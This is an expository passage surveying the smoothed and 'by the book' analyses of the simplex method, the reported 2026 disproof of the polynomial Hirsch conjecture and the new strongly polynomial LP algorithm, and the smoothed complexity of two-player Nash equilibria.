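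To create the random starting vertex mentioned earlier, Vershynin adds d new constraints whose rows form a small cluster around a random direction. In the dual picture, a new point can change the solution only if it lies beyond the facet that the objective's ray passes through. At least half of all directions do not lie beyond that facet, so with constant probability the whole cluster leaves the solution unchanged. If a new constraint is tight at the solution, the algorithm draws another cluster. With this method, the usable noise is about sigma rather than sigma^5, and the number of pivots has the same exponent as the number of corners.

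For large n, these walks take fewer than n − d pivots, the upper bound that the original Hirsch conjecture of 1957 proposed for the distance between any two vertices. Noise creates these short routes without removing many vertices. Even when the rows are pure Gaussian noise, the expected number of vertices grows exponentially with d.

### Perimeter divided by edge length

Kelner and Spielman (2005) found a simpler way to count edges while trying to use random noise to build a simplex algorithm that takes polynomial time on every input. Noise normally changes the answer to a linear program, so they first turned the program into the question of whether a certain region is bounded. The answer to this question does not depend on the right-hand side b, so the algorithm can choose b at random. The algorithm never has to walk on the original region, so it does not matter if that region has only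 long routes between its vertices.

*Tighter Bounds for the Randomized Polynomial-Time Simplex Algorithm for Linear Programming* (2025) revisits the bound on the number of edges in the shadow. Suppose the region contains a ball of radius 1 and fits inside one of radius k, and let λ be the size of the random shifts in b. For small λ, the shadow's expected perimeter is little more than 2πk, while its edges have an expected length of at least λ/(6·√(dn)). Dividing the perimeter by the edge length bounds the number of edges. If a walk takes too long, the algorithm rescales the coordinates and tries again, and each failure at least halves the region's volume.

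Dadush and Huiberts applied this argument to noise in the constraint matrix and obtained

d^2·√(log n)·sigma^-2 + d^3·(log n)^1.5,

which improves on all the earlier bounds. Their proof starts from the fact that a polygon's perimeter is the sum of its edge lengths. A set of d rows contributes an edge to the slice if its hull is a facet and the plane cuts that facet. The expected perimeter is therefore the sum, over all sets of d rows, of the probability that the set contributes an edge times the expected length of that edge when it does. If each of these expected lengths is at least ℓ, the sum is at least ℓ times the expected number of edges, and

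expected number of edges ≤ expected perimeter / ℓ.

(The proof leaves out sets so unlikely that together they add at most two edges.)

The slice lies inside a disc whose radius is the length of the longest row when projected onto the plane, and a convex shape never has a longer perimeter than a disc containing it. The expected perimeter is at most 2π·(1 + 4·sigma·√(log n)). With a thousand constraints and a sigma of 0.01, this is 6.9, compared with 6.3 for a circle of radius 1.

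To bound the edge length, we fix the flat sheet that contains a facet. The sheet meets the plane in a line, and the edge is the part of this line inside the facet. Noise still moves the facet's d corners within the sheet, shifting each one independently by about sigma in the direction of the line, so the facet is unlikely to be thin in that direction. The longest segment parallel to the line that fits inside the facet has an expected length of at least about sigma/√d.

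The line may miss this longest segment and cut off only a small tip of the facet. Parallel segments shrink at most in proportion as they approach the facet's rim, so the edge is very short only if the line passes very close to the rim. The sideways movement of the corners makes that unlikely. In the range that matters, the Gaussian density changes only by a constant factor over a distance of about sigma/√(d·log n), and the risk of a bad cut costs this distance divided by d. Multiplying gives

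ℓ ≈ sigma/√d × sigma/(d·√(d·log n)) = sigma^2/(d^2·√(log n)),

and dividing the perimeter by ℓ gives the first term of the bound. The second term covers larger noise. Spielman and Teng had to prove that short distances are improbable, while this argument needs only an average.

To create a starting vertex, Dadush and Huiberts place 2d − 2 new constraints symmetrically around a random objective. This vertex always maximises that objective, whereas Vershynin's did so only with high probability. Dadush and Huiberts's bound on the complete algorithm is the same as their bound on the slice.

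### Noise that is not Gaussian

The perimeter argument uses only a few properties of the noise. Let L be the maximum rate at which the logarithm of the noise's density changes with distance, and let τ be the smallest standard deviation of the noise along any line. If the noise rarely moves a row far, the bound is about d^1.5·L/τ. For Laplace noise, whose density falls exponentially with distance from the centre, L is √d/sigma and τ is at least sigma/√d, so the bound is about d^2.5·sigma^-2.

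Gaussian noise is harder to treat because its density falls proportionally faster the further it is from the centre, so no single L works everywhere. Dadush and Huiberts therefore replace it with a hybrid that is Gaussian near the centre and Laplace further out, which changes the expected number of edges by at most one.

The argument fails for noise spread evenly over an interval, because the density drops abruptly to zero at the ends, which makes L infinite. Rounding errors look much more like this than like a Gaussian. *Some problems in asymptotic convex geometry and random matrices* describes bounded noise as a common model, and raises the possibility of perturbing only the objective and leaving the constraints alone. Dadush and Huiberts cite a proof that this works for one family of problems, sending goods through a network at least cost. A standard algorithm for these problems, which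 is equivalent to a shadow vertex method, is fast when only the costs are noisy.

### Long edges and sharp corners

The perimeter argument counts an edge as if its length were only about sigma^2, even if the edge is long in the base instance and so usually stays long after the noise. Huiberts, Lee and Zhang (2025), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Smoothed Complexity of the Simplex Method*, avoided this loose estimate by counting long and short edges differently. Because the perimeter is bounded, at most about 1/s edges can be longer than a chosen threshold s.

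The turning of the polygon's boundary limits the number of short edges. Suppose the far end of each edge lies at least a distance h from the line through the previous edge. The boundary must then turn by an angle of at least h/s before any edge shorter than s. The turns add up to 2π, so there are at most about s/h short edges. Adding the bound of about 1/s on the number of long edges gives 1/s + s/h, which is smallest when s = √h, where it is about 1/√h.

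A regular polygon with 100 sides and radius 1 shows that the count is realistic. Its edges are 0.063 long, it turns by 0.063 radians at each corner, and each new corner lies a distance h of about 0.004 from the line through the previous edge. The formula 1/√h gives about 16, which is the number of sides divided by 2π.

With two variables, noise keeps h at about sigma, and the number of edges is about sigma^-1/2, which nearly matches a known lower bound. With more variables, the proof obtains h as a product. The distance from a facet's sheet to the nearest other row contributes sigma, and the distance between the plane's cut and the facet's rim contributes sigma^2. Hence h is about sigma^3, and the bound is

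d^(13/4)·(log n)^(5/4)·sigma^-3/2.

The exponent of log n was 7/4 in the earlier version. The new bound has a higher power of d than Dadush and Huiberts's bound, so it is smaller only when sigma is below about d^-2.5·(log n)^-1.5, which is about 0.0006 for 10 variables and 20 constraints.

### A random objective

All these proofs let the adversary know the plane of the walk in advance. The adversary can then line up the constraints with the plane so that the projection is nearly degenerate, and only the noise in the constraints prevents this. Huiberts and colleagues needed two steps to rule it out, and each cost a factor of at least sigma^-1/2. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, let the algorithm provide the randomness instead. It draws an objective Z, with all directions equally likely, and makes three walks:

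1. With every entry of b replaced by 1, it starts from a random added vertex, as Vershynin's method does, and walks to the vertex that maximises Z.
2. It adds a variable that moves b from all ones to its real values, and walks until it reaches the original feasible region, at the vertex that maximises Z there.
3. It changes the objective from Z to c on the original region.

Each walk has a random objective at one end, so the adversary chooses the constraints before the plane is determined and cannot align them with it.

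Bach and Huiberts also count corners of the shadow itself rather than edges of the slice. Suppose a vertex x maximises an objective y. As in the dual picture, y is a sum of the d tight rows with non-negative weights. Moving to a neighbouring vertex releases one tight constraint, and the value of y falls by that constraint's weight times its slack at the neighbour. Two facts ensure that this fall is large enough. For 99% of the vertices on the walk, some objective along the way gives every tight row a weight of at least 0.005/d. This follows from the randomness of Z alone, by a theorem from a companion paper, *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025). And at 80% or more of the vertices, the noise gives every constraint that is not tight a slack of at least

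sigma·|x| / (5000·d^1.5·(ln n)^1.5),

where |x| is the distance of x from the origin.

The fall in y replaces h in the previous argument. It is proportional to sigma rather than sigma^3, so 1/√h becomes proportional to sigma^(-1/2).

Two complications remain. The shadow, unlike the slice, can extend very far from the origin, so the proof measures each edge relative to its distance from the origin. Also, as the objective turns towards c, the random part Z matters less and less. The proof therefore cuts the walk into stretches that end at Z + c, Z + 2c, Z + 4c and so on. From one stretch to the next, the guaranteed turn at each corner halves, but so does the total angle left to turn, and the two effects cancel. After a number of doublings proportional to d·log n, the objective is so close to c that the rest of the walk contains at most seven vertices on average. The final bound on the number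 of pivots is

d^(11/4)·(log n)^(7/4)·sigma^-1/2 + d^3·(log n)^2.

The table compares the bounds on the number of corners for small sigma, leaving out constants.

| Work | Bound for small sigma | Growth when sigma shrinks a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Spielman and Teng | n·d^3·sigma^-6 | 10^12 |
| Deshpande and Spielman | n^2·log n·d·sigma^-2 | 10,000 |
| Vershynin | d^3·sigma^-4 | 10^8 |
| Dadush and Huiberts | d^2·√(log n)·sigma^-2 | 10,000 |
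| Huiberts and colleagues | d^(13/4)·(log n)^(5/4)·sigma^-3/2 | 1,000 |
| Bach and Huiberts | d^(11/4)·(log n)^(7/4)·sigma^-1/2 | 10 |

Spielman and Teng's bound for the complete algorithm contains a factor of sigma^-30, so it grows by a factor of 10^60 when sigma shrinks by a factor of 100. The survey *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) measures the progress since 2004 by the fall in the exponent of 1/sigma from 30 to 1/2.

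The bounds describe growth but predict running time poorly. For the earlier example of 10 variables, 20 constraints and a sigma of 0.01, Dadush and Huiberts's formula gives about 1.7 million and Bach and Huiberts's about 47,000, compared with 184,756 possible sets of 10 tight constraints. With the constants from Bach and Huiberts's proof included, the bound for a single walk is about 8 × 10^10, while Dantzig's experience suggests about 30 pivots.

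### Lower bounds

A polygon that lies between two concentric circles of nearly equal radius must have many edges. If the radii are 1 and 1.01, an edge that stays outside the inner circle is at most about 0.28 long, and the perimeter is at least 6.28, so the polygon has at least 23 edges. Narrowing the gap to 0.0001 raises the minimum to 223. In general, a small gap of width w requires at least about 2.2/√w edges.

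Huiberts and colleagues used this to prove the first substantial lower bound for small noise. They constructed 4d − 13 points in d dimensions whose slice is almost a perfect circle, with a gap of about 4^-d. Noise moves the hull by about sigma·d·√(log d) and widens the gap by a similar amount. The perturbed slice still has at least about 1/√(sigma·d·√(log d)) edges, up to a limit of about 2^d. The bound applies to the shadow vertex rule with both objectives fixed in advance. Their computer experiments suggest that the number of edges in this construction may grow like sigma^-3/4. If so, Bach and Huiberts could not have reached sigma^-1/2 without the random objective.

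Bach and Huiberts's own lower bound applies to every pivot rule, because it depends on the feasible region and not on the path an algorithm takes through it. The adversary spreads the rows so densely over a sphere that every direction is within sigma of one of them, which takes at most (4/sigma)^d rows. The feasible region and the convex hull of the rows are then both nearly balls, and they remain so after the noise is added. A flat facet of either body must fit inside a thin shell, so its width is at most a constant times the square root of the shell's thickness.

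A route from the vertex that maximises an objective to the one that minimises it corresponds to a chain of facets leading from one side of the hull to the other. Each pivot replaces only one of a facet's d corners, so after d − 1 pivots the new facet still shares a corner with the old one, and the route has advanced by no more than a facet's width. With probability at least 1 − n^-d, every such route has at least

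√(d − 1) / (24·√(sigma·√(ln(4/sigma))))

pivots. With three variables and a sigma of 10^-5, this comes to 10 pivots, on a program with 6.4 × 10^16 constraints. With a sigma of 10^-7, it is 92. Bach and Huiberts say that the result is no guide to real-world performance. It does show that any bound polynomial in d, log n and 1/sigma must grow at least like sigma^-1/2, up to logarithmic factors, whichever pivot rule the method uses.

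The huge number of constraints limits this conclusion. When n is (4/sigma)^d, the quantity n^(1/(2d)) is about 2·sigma^-1/2, so a bound containing this factor could otherwise depend less on sigma. For programs with a few constraints per variable, the theorem does not rule out a pivot rule whose number of steps depends less on the noise.

### The remaining gaps

The upper and lower bounds differ most in their dependence on the number of variables, d. The upper bound grows like d^(11/4) and the lower bound like √d, so for 100 variables they differ by a factor of about 32,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Bach and Huiberts expect both to improve. They suspect that a factor of √(d·ln n) in the upper bound, which comes from the part of the walk close to c, could shrink to about √(ln d) or √(ln n). For large noise, the number of steps should approach Borgwardt's d^1.5·√(log n) for purely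 random programs, but the upper bound still contains d^3·(log n)^2. When both objectives are fixed, the exponent of 1/sigma is known only to lie between 1/2 and 3/2.

No one has matched the lower bound on route length with an equally general upper bound. *A Spectral Approach to Polytope Diameter* (2021) comes close. It shows that after the noise is added, with high probability, vertices making up any chosen fraction of the total weight below 1, under a suitable weighting, lie within polynomially many steps of one another. The remaining vertices could still be far away.

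Now that the upper and lower bounds have the same exponent of sigma, Bach and Huiberts think it more fruitful to look for models that describe the algorithm and its inputs more directly than Gaussian noise does.

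## What the noise model leaves out of real simplex software, and the linear programming results of 2026

Eleon Bach, Alexander Black, Sophie Huiberts and Sean Kafer proposed such a model in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (October 2025). They call smoothed analysis a breakthrough that led to sound theorems, but they doubt that it explains why simplex software is fast. Its noise produces linear programs unlike those people solve in practice, and the algorithm in its theorems differs from those solvers run.

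### Zeros, digits and related coefficients

In most practical linear programs, fewer than one entry of A in a thousand is nonzero, because each constraint involves only a few variables. Gaussian noise makes every entry nonzero, so a program with even one exact zero has probability 0 in the model. Spielman and Teng pointed out this weakness and suggested, as a possible remedy, perturbing only the nonzero entries or multiplying each entry by a random factor.

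That remedy fails for at least one pivot rule. Bland's rule numbers the variables and always makes the first move, in that order, that raises the objective. On the tilted cube with three variables, a tilt of 1/4 and x3 as the objective, it starts at the origin and visits all eight vertices, where x3 takes the values 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1. The rule considers only which moves raise the objective, not by how much. The cube has four tilts, two for x2 and two for x3, and the eight vertices keep their order as long as each tilt lies between 0 and 1/2. Changing every nonzero entry by a few per cent therefore moves the vertices slightly but doesn't change the route. With d variables the route still has 2^d − 1 pivots, so Bland's rule has exponential smoothed complexity under this kind of noise.

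Solvers do not rely on Bland's rule for speed, and the example does not show how the shadow vertex rule performs when the zeros stay. But Bach and colleagues know of no other proposed noise model that preserves zeros.

A second difficulty comes from solver companies' advice to enter coefficients with as many digits as possible. Rounding can turn exactly dependent constraints into almost dependent ones, and the solver may then have to work with equations that magnify errors. The smoothed bounds, however, fall as sigma grows. Bach and Huiberts's bound on the number of pivots drops to a tenth when sigma is a hundred times larger, which seems to predict that cruder data make the solver faster. The theorem can be defended on the grounds that it counts pivots in exact arithmetic, which excludes the trouble with rounding, and that a lower upper bound does not imply a shorter run. But this defense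 means giving up the idea that sigma represents rounding error.

The test program PILOT4 illustrates the problem with instead interpreting sigma as measurement error. One of its constraints requires a sum of 28 terms, with coefficients such as 15.79081 and 717.562256, to be at least 23.387405. If each coefficient changes independently by as little as 0.1%, the original solution falls short by about 35 on average, or 150% of the required minimum. Bach and colleagues infer that the coefficients must be accurate and related to one another in ways that independent errors destroy.

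That inference does not necessarily follow. The example comes from robust optimisation, which looks for solutions that remain acceptable when the data are wrong, and researchers in that field usually conclude that the original solution is unsafe. Either way, independent noise has replaced the planner's problem with one that has a noticeably different answer, so a fast run on the second problem is weak evidence about the first.

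### What solvers do instead

The most common pivot rule in practice is the steepest-edge rule, which chooses the edge along which the objective rises fastest per unit of distance. Solvers rarely use the shadow vertex rule, partly because it is hard to follow reliably in rounded arithmetic. No theorem comparable to the smoothed analysis of the shadow vertex rule exists for steepest edge. A single pivot can improve the objective by an arbitrarily small amount, so adding up the guaranteed gain from each pivot does not give a strong bound.

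Solvers also accept a point that violates each constraint by up to a fixed feasibility tolerance, instead of looking for an exact vertex. They do this because standard floating-point numbers carry about 16 significant digits, and solving a system of equations can lose many of them. The system's condition number measures this loss. With a condition number of 10^10, the solution can lose 10 digits, leaving an error of about 10^-6. The default feasibility tolerance is 10^-6 in the commercial solvers Gurobi and MOSEK and in Google's open-source Glop, and 10^-7 in the open-source HiGHS. A similar optimality tolerance applies to the test for whether the objective can still improve.

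A fixed tolerance makes sense only if the numbers in a program have a reasonable size. Gurobi's manual recommends nonzero matrix entries between 0.001 and 10^6 and right-hand sides of at most 10^4. The HiGHS documentation advises choosing units in which the solution's entries are around 1.

Finally, solvers add noise on purpose. If more than d constraints are tight at a vertex, a pivot may exchange one of them for another without leaving the vertex, and the method can stall. Small random changes to the bounds or the objective break these ties. Developers of Gurobi and MOSEK confirmed in interviews that all their simplex codes do this, starting with changes of about the size of the tolerance and increasing them if the method makes too little progress. Practitioners had noticed that more aggressive perturbation tends to work better, but had no theory to explain why.

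### By the book analysis

Bach and colleagues call their approach "by the book" analysis, after the textbooks on writing simplex codes that they started from. They observed the software and its inputs, turned these observations into assumptions, and only then looked for a theorem. They read the source code of HiGHS and Glop and the manuals of Gurobi and MOSEK, and interviewed developers. Their model of a simplex solver includes tolerances, scaling and deliberate perturbation, but keeps the shadow vertex rule and exact arithmetic for the sake of a proof.

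The program to solve is to maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, where no row of A is longer than 1. Let F be the feasibility tolerance and G the optimality tolerance. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It loosens every constraint by its own random amount between 0 and F, most likely close to F/2. Every point of the enlarged region satisfies the original constraints up to the tolerance.
2. It adds an auxiliary variable that relaxes the constraints enough to provide a starting vertex, and then reduces this variable to 0. This leaves it at the vertex that maximises a random objective θ of length 1.
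3. It follows the shadow from θ towards c and stops at c + G·θ. The difference from c is within the optimality tolerance, so a solver would accept the result as optimal.

The expected number of pivots is at most a constant times

d^1.5 · ln n · √( (M/F) · ln( d·κ·N·ln n / (F·G) ) ).

Here κ is the largest condition number of any d rows of the constraints, and N bounds the size of the objective over the region. Both appear only inside a logarithm. M is the region's mean width, which is the distance between two parallel walls that just enclose the region, averaged over all directions. The unit cube in 1,000 dimensions has a mean width of about 25.

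The expectation is only over the algorithm's own random choices. The adversary picks A, b and c, and the algorithm never changes A, so every zero in A stays zero.

| | Smoothed bound of Bach and Huiberts | By the book bound |
|---|---|---|
| Source of randomness | errors in A and b, and the algorithm's choices | the algorithm's choices |
| Zeros in A | disappear | remain |
| Problem solved | the perturbed program, exactly | the original program, up to tolerances |
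| Growth with the number of variables | d^(11/4) | d^(3/2), times the growth of √M |
| Growth as noise or tolerance shrinks | sigma^(-1/2) | F^(-1/2) |

### Why loosening the constraints shortens the walk

The proof reuses ideas from the smoothed bounds. The random amounts have scale sigma = F/(4·ln(n + d)), and the density of the noise changes only gradually over a distance of sigma. So for each constraint other than the d that define a vertex, the probability that it holds with a slack below w is at most 31·w/sigma times the probability that it fails. The proof can ignore vertices where many constraints are likely to fail, because they almost never belong to the feasible region. For the remaining vertices, the expected number of failing constraints is at most 4d·ln n, so setting w to sigma/(1240·d·ln n) keeps the chance of any slack below w to about 10%.

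The other half of the argument uses the random objective, as Bach and Huiberts did. At 90% of the vertices on the walk, some objective along the way gives every tight constraint a substantial weight. Suppose a pivot connects two vertices that have both properties, and let ρ be a fixed threshold. If the constraint the pivot releases has a weight of at least ρ in the random objective, the value of that objective falls by at least ρ·w. Otherwise, the objective must turn a long way towards c before the pivot happens.

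Neither can happen too often, because the region's width limits the total fall and the tolerance G limits the total turning. The number of pivots is therefore at most X/ρ + Y·ρ, where X is proportional to M/w and Y is proportional to d times a logarithm. The best ρ gives 2·√(X·Y), which is why the bound has a square root.

This is the first theoretical account of why larger perturbations help. It probably overstates the effect. It suggests that a tolerance 100 times larger could make the method ten times faster, and Bach and colleagues know of no report of an effect that large. They think this is because the proof derives the length of each step from the noise alone and ignores the shape of the region. For a region that is nearly a ball, with an enormous number of constraints, the dependence on √(M/F) is unavoidable up to smaller factors.

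### How well the assumptions hold

The bound is only useful if M is moderate on real programs. Bach and colleagues estimated M on two collections of test problems, MIPLIB 2017 and the older NETLIB, by measuring each region's width in 100 random directions. In MIPLIB, 165 of the 177 mean widths they list are below 10^4, and most are smaller than the mean width of a unit cube with the same number of variables. In NETLIB, 18 of 58 exceed 10^4, and they suspect poor scaling is the reason.

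They left out another 56 NETLIB programs because the solver found the region empty or unbounded. An unbounded region has no finite mean width, so the theorem as it stands does not cover it. They also measured the programs as users had written them, before the simplifying and rescaling that a solver does first. Nobody has yet tested whether programs with a large mean width take more pivots.

The by-the-book bound predicts the number of pivots as poorly as the smoothed bounds do. With the proof's constants, a mean width of 1,000 and tolerances of 10^-6, it allows about 10^10 pivots for the final walk on a program with 10 variables and 20 constraints. It grows more slowly with size, though. Doubling the number of variables multiplies it by about 2.8 if M stays fixed, and multiplies the smoothed bound by 6.7, while in practice the number of pivots roughly doubles.

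The model still differs from the software in several ways. HiGHS perturbs only the objective c in advance, not the bounds, and only when it runs the dual simplex method, a variant that keeps the optimality conditions satisfied while it works towards a feasible point. Solvers draw their noise uniformly from an interval, add more during the run, and let pivots violate constraints slightly to improve numerical stability. Bach and colleagues also departed from their own method when they switched from the region's diameter, which they first planned to use, to mean width because it gave a better theorem. The approach answers the objection about zeros and replaces sigma with quantities that one can look up or measure, but the objection about the pivot rule applies to it as much as to smoothed analysis.

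### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false

By-the-book analysis allows the walk to go slightly outside the exact region. A November 2026 result shows that any polynomial guarantee requires some freedom of this kind.

A polytope is a bounded region with flat sides, called facets, and its diameter is the largest number of edges needed to get from one vertex to another by the shortest route. The Hirsch conjecture said that a polytope with n facets in d dimensions has a diameter of at most n − d. In 2010 Francisco Santos disproved it with an example about 5% above that limit. This left open the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which says that some polynomial in d and n bounds the diameter of every polytope. Gil Kalai ran an open online collaboration on it in 2010, called polymath3, which neither proved nor disproved it.

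On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that an unnamed internal model produced it, and the proof-checking software Lean has verified it. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, states the theorem for simple polytopes, which are d-dimensional polytopes with exactly d facets meeting at each vertex. For every constant C > 1, some simple d-dimensional polytope with 2d facets has a diameter greater than d^C.

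Huiberts describes a stronger version, in which a single step can go from a vertex to any other vertex on the same s(n)-dimensional face. Here s(n) can be any function that grows more slowly than every power of n, such as (log n)^5, and s(n) = 1 gives ordinary edges. For any such s(n), there are simple polytopes with n facets on which some pairs of vertices are still more than polynomially many steps apart. The dimension of these polytopes also grows more slowly than every power of n.

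From any starting vertex of the new polytopes, some other vertex is at least half the diameter away, and an objective whose only optimum is that vertex forces a long walk under every pivot rule. So no simplex method that visits only exact vertices of the original region runs in polynomial time in the worst case. On the Klee–Minty cube, by contrast, the optimum is next to the starting vertex, and the pivot rule takes a long detour.

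Huiberts thinks the practical relevance is limited. According to an AI system she consulted, the smallest polytope in the construction has dimension 10^(10^19). She also thinks that the picture of a walk along exact vertices was "a gross oversimplification" of what solvers do, and that this simplification makes the lower bound possible.

Her one positive conclusion is that perturbing the bounds now provably speeds up the simplex method. Before November, a clever pivot rule might still have made exact walks polynomial, and perturbation might have been merely convenient. We now know of regions on which every exact walk can take more than polynomially many pivots, while the perturbed method needs an expected number that is polynomial in d, ln n, M/F and the logarithms in its bound. The comparison isn't quite even, because the perturbed method stops at a point that is optimal only up to the tolerances,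 and its bound is large when the region is very wide compared with F.

A small enough perturbation leaves the network of edges of a simple polytope unchanged, so the "by the book" bound also limits the polytope's diameter. Together, the two theorems therefore imply that for the diameter to exceed every polynomial, the polytope must have details that are more than polynomially small compared with its width, unless the numbers describing it have more than polynomially many digits. Noise of a fixed relative size wipes out such details, so the smoothed theorems are unaffected. Even if an adversary chooses one of the new polytopes as the base instance, the expected number of pivots after the noise is still polynomial in d, n and 1/sigma.

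### A strongly polynomial algorithm

OpenAI released a second result on the same day, an algorithm that solves every linear program in strongly polynomial time. This means that the number of arithmetic operations and comparisons is at most a polynomial in d and n, however many digits the entries of A, b and c have, and that the intermediate numbers fit in polynomial space.

Khachiyan's ellipsoid method is only weakly polynomial, because its number of operations also grows with L, the number of bits needed to write down the data. Interior-point methods, which move through the middle of the region instead of along its edges, are also only weakly polynomial. *Optimization in Theory and Practice* gives a typical bound of about n^3.5·log(1/epsilon) operations for an approximate solution with error epsilon. Longer coefficients can make the best vertex and the next best closer in value, so an exact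 answer needs a smaller epsilon and more rounds. For a program with 10 variables and 20 constraints, a strongly polynomial algorithm has the same limit on the number of operations whether the coefficients have three digits or three thousand, although each operation takes longer on longer numbers.

Stephen Smale had put the question on his list of mathematical problems for the 21st century. *Interior point methods are not worse than simplex* cites a 2022 proof that no interior-point method of the usual type, which uses a "self-concordant barrier" to stay away from the boundary of the feasible region, is strongly polynomial. The refutation of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture likewise rules out a walk along the region's own vertices. The new algorithm must therefore work differently from both the interior-point and simplex methods that solvers use today.

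Kalai lists the algorithm together with a polynomial-time method for certain stochastic games, and he was especially pleased by the progress on diameters. He learned of the results from Jesús De Loera, who is planning an online seminar to study them. Huiberts wrote that the results mark "the end of an era" and that such results had felt inevitable.

Neither result explains why the simplex method is fast, which was Spielman and Teng's question. A worst-case algorithm shows that linear programs are tractable, which the ellipsoid method had already established. Smoothed analysis and by the book analysis explain the speed of one method on a problem already known to be tractable. Nobody has a weakly or strongly polynomial-time algorithm for bimatrix games, so a polynomial smoothed bound for the Lemke–Howson algorithm would have been evidence that typical games are tractable.

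## Two-player games under small noise: Chen, Deng and Teng

Chen and colleagues proved in 2006 that no algorithm finds Nash equilibria of bimatrix games in smoothed polynomial time unless PPAD is contained in RP. Many researchers had expected the opposite, because results for zero-sum games had so far carried over to general games. Nash's theorem extended one that von Neumann had proved for zero-sum games in 1928. Lemke and Howson's algorithm of 1964 was the counterpart of the simplex method, and both take exponential time in the worst case. The simplex method was known to run in polynomial time on average and under noise, and Chen and colleagues write that this history gave reason to be "quite optimistic" about the Lemke–Howson algorithm too.

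### The Lemke–Howson algorithm on matching pennies

The algorithm requires nonnegative payoffs, so we add 1 to every payoff of matching pennies, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. The row player now gets 2 if the coins match, the column player gets 2 if they differ, and the other player gets 0 in each case.

The algorithm gives every action a weight: x1 and x2 for the row player's heads and tails, y1 and y2 for the column player's. A player's weights need not add up to 1, but they can't be negative, and no action of the opponent may earn more than 1 against them. This gives four constraints:

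- 2·x1 ≤ 1, for the column player's tails;
- 2·x2 ≤ 1, for the column player's heads;
- 2·y1 ≤ 1, for the row player's heads;
- 2·y2 ≤ 1, for the row player's tails.

An action whose constraint is tight is a best response, because no other action can earn more than 1. We call an action settled if its weight is 0 or it is a best response. If all four actions are settled and the weights are not all zero, dividing each player's weights by their sum gives a Nash equilibrium, since both players then use only best responses.

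At the start all weights are 0, so every action is settled, but this is not an equilibrium. The algorithm picks one action, here the row player's heads, and raises its weight until a constraint becomes tight.

| Pivot | Weight that rises from 0 to 1/2 | New best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 (row player's heads) | column player's tails |
| 2 | y2 (column player's tails) | row player's tails |
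| 3 | x2 (row player's tails) | column player's heads |
| 4 | y1 (column player's heads) | row player's heads |

After the first pivot, the column player's tails is settled twice over, because its weight is 0 and it is also a best response. The algorithm can therefore raise its weight and keep it settled. Doing so makes the row player's tails settled twice over, and the algorithm continues in the same way. The fourth pivot settles the row player's heads, the only action still unsettled, and the algorithm stops. All four weights are 1/2, so both players toss fair coins.

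As in the simplex method, each pivot moves from a vertex of a region to a neighbouring vertex. But there is no objective to increase, and there is no pivot rule to choose because the action that is settled twice determines the next move. The only choice is which action to unsettle at the start, so a game with n actions per player has 2n possible runs. If no ties occur, a run follows a path like those in End-of-Line, so it never repeats a vertex and must end at an equilibrium.

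Savani and von Stengel (2006), in *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games*, constructed games with d actions per player, for every even d, on which all 2d runs of the Lemke–Howson algorithm are exponentially long. The shortest run grows like 1.618^(3d/4) and the longest like 1.618^(3d/2). For 100 actions, these formulas give about 5 × 10^15 and 2 × 10^31 pivots, ignoring constant factors. No first choice avoids the long runs in these games, whereas a different first pivot lets simplex solve the Klee–Minty program at once.

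Other methods solve these games easily. Each game's only equilibrium uses every action, so a program that tests the full supports first finds it by solving one set of linear equations. Savani and von Stengel therefore also built games in which the two players have different numbers of actions. On these, searching through the supports takes exponential time on average as well.

Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues write in *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (2020) that the algorithm nevertheless does much better in practice than in the worst case. It was in much the same position as the simplex method after Klee and Minty's paper.

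### Random games and the smoothed conjecture

Random games gave a second reason for optimism. Suppose every payoff in a game with n actions per player is drawn independently from a normal or a uniform distribution. A pair of actions, one per player, is an equilibrium if the row player's payoff is the largest in its column and the column player's payoff is the largest in its row. Each of these events has probability 1/n, and there are n^2 pairs, so the expected number of such equilibria is exactly 1, although for large n about 37% of random games have none.

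Equilibria in which each player mixes two actions are more common. For any two rows, each column can be plotted as a point in the plane whose coordinates are the column player's payoffs against those rows. The columns that are best responses to some mixture of the two rows are corners of the convex hull of the n points. This hull is a random polygon, like the ones in the smoothed analysis of the simplex method. Having many corners helps here, because the expected number of two-action equilibria grows at least like the square of the number of corners. The number of corners grows at least like log n for uniform payoffs and √(log n) for normal ones.

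Bárány, Vempala and Vetta (2007), in *Nash Equilibria in Random Games*, used this to show that the probability of finding no two-action equilibrium is at most of order 1/log n for normal payoffs and 1/(log n)^2 for uniform ones. Trying all supports of size one and then size two therefore usually finds an equilibrium, in time of order n^3·log log n.

An algorithm that is usually fast can still have a large expected running time. When the search fails, the algorithm has to fall back on something like Lemke–Howson, whose best known bound is about 2.598^n. For 100 actions this is 3 × 10^41, and multiplying by a failure probability of order 1/log n hardly reduces it. Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues (2025), in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game*, report that it had been an open question for 20 years whether an algorithm with polynomial expected time exists. They found one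 for most random games in which each payoff is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise.

In their simplest case, for example with 100 actions per player and p = 0.1, each of the 10,000 pairs of actions pays both players 1 with probability 0.01, and any such pair is an equilibrium. The probability that no such pair exists is about 2 × 10^-44, so the 3 × 10^41 steps add less than one step to the average. For smaller p, the algorithm looks for longer cycles of actions that support a mixed equilibrium. Collevecchio and colleagues left the question open for normal payoffs.

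Encouraged by the result on random games, Spielman and Teng conjectured that bimatrix games are solvable in smoothed polynomial time. In this model, an adversary chooses base matrices with entries between −1 and 1, and every entry receives an independent error, either uniform between −sigma and sigma or Gaussian with standard deviation sigma. The question about Lemke–Howson is a special case. Bárány and colleagues had noticed that if their analysis worked for payoffs with arbitrary means, it would give a fast randomised algorithm for approximate equilibria of every game.

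### An equilibrium of the noisy game nearly solves the original

Suppose that noise changes every payoff by at most sigma, turning A and B into A' and B'. Then every Nash equilibrium (x, y) of the noisy game is a 2·sigma-approximate equilibrium of the original.

The proof takes two lines. The expected payoff x·Ay is an average of the entries of A, with weights that add up to 1, so replacing A by A' changes it by at most sigma. For any other strategy z of the row player,

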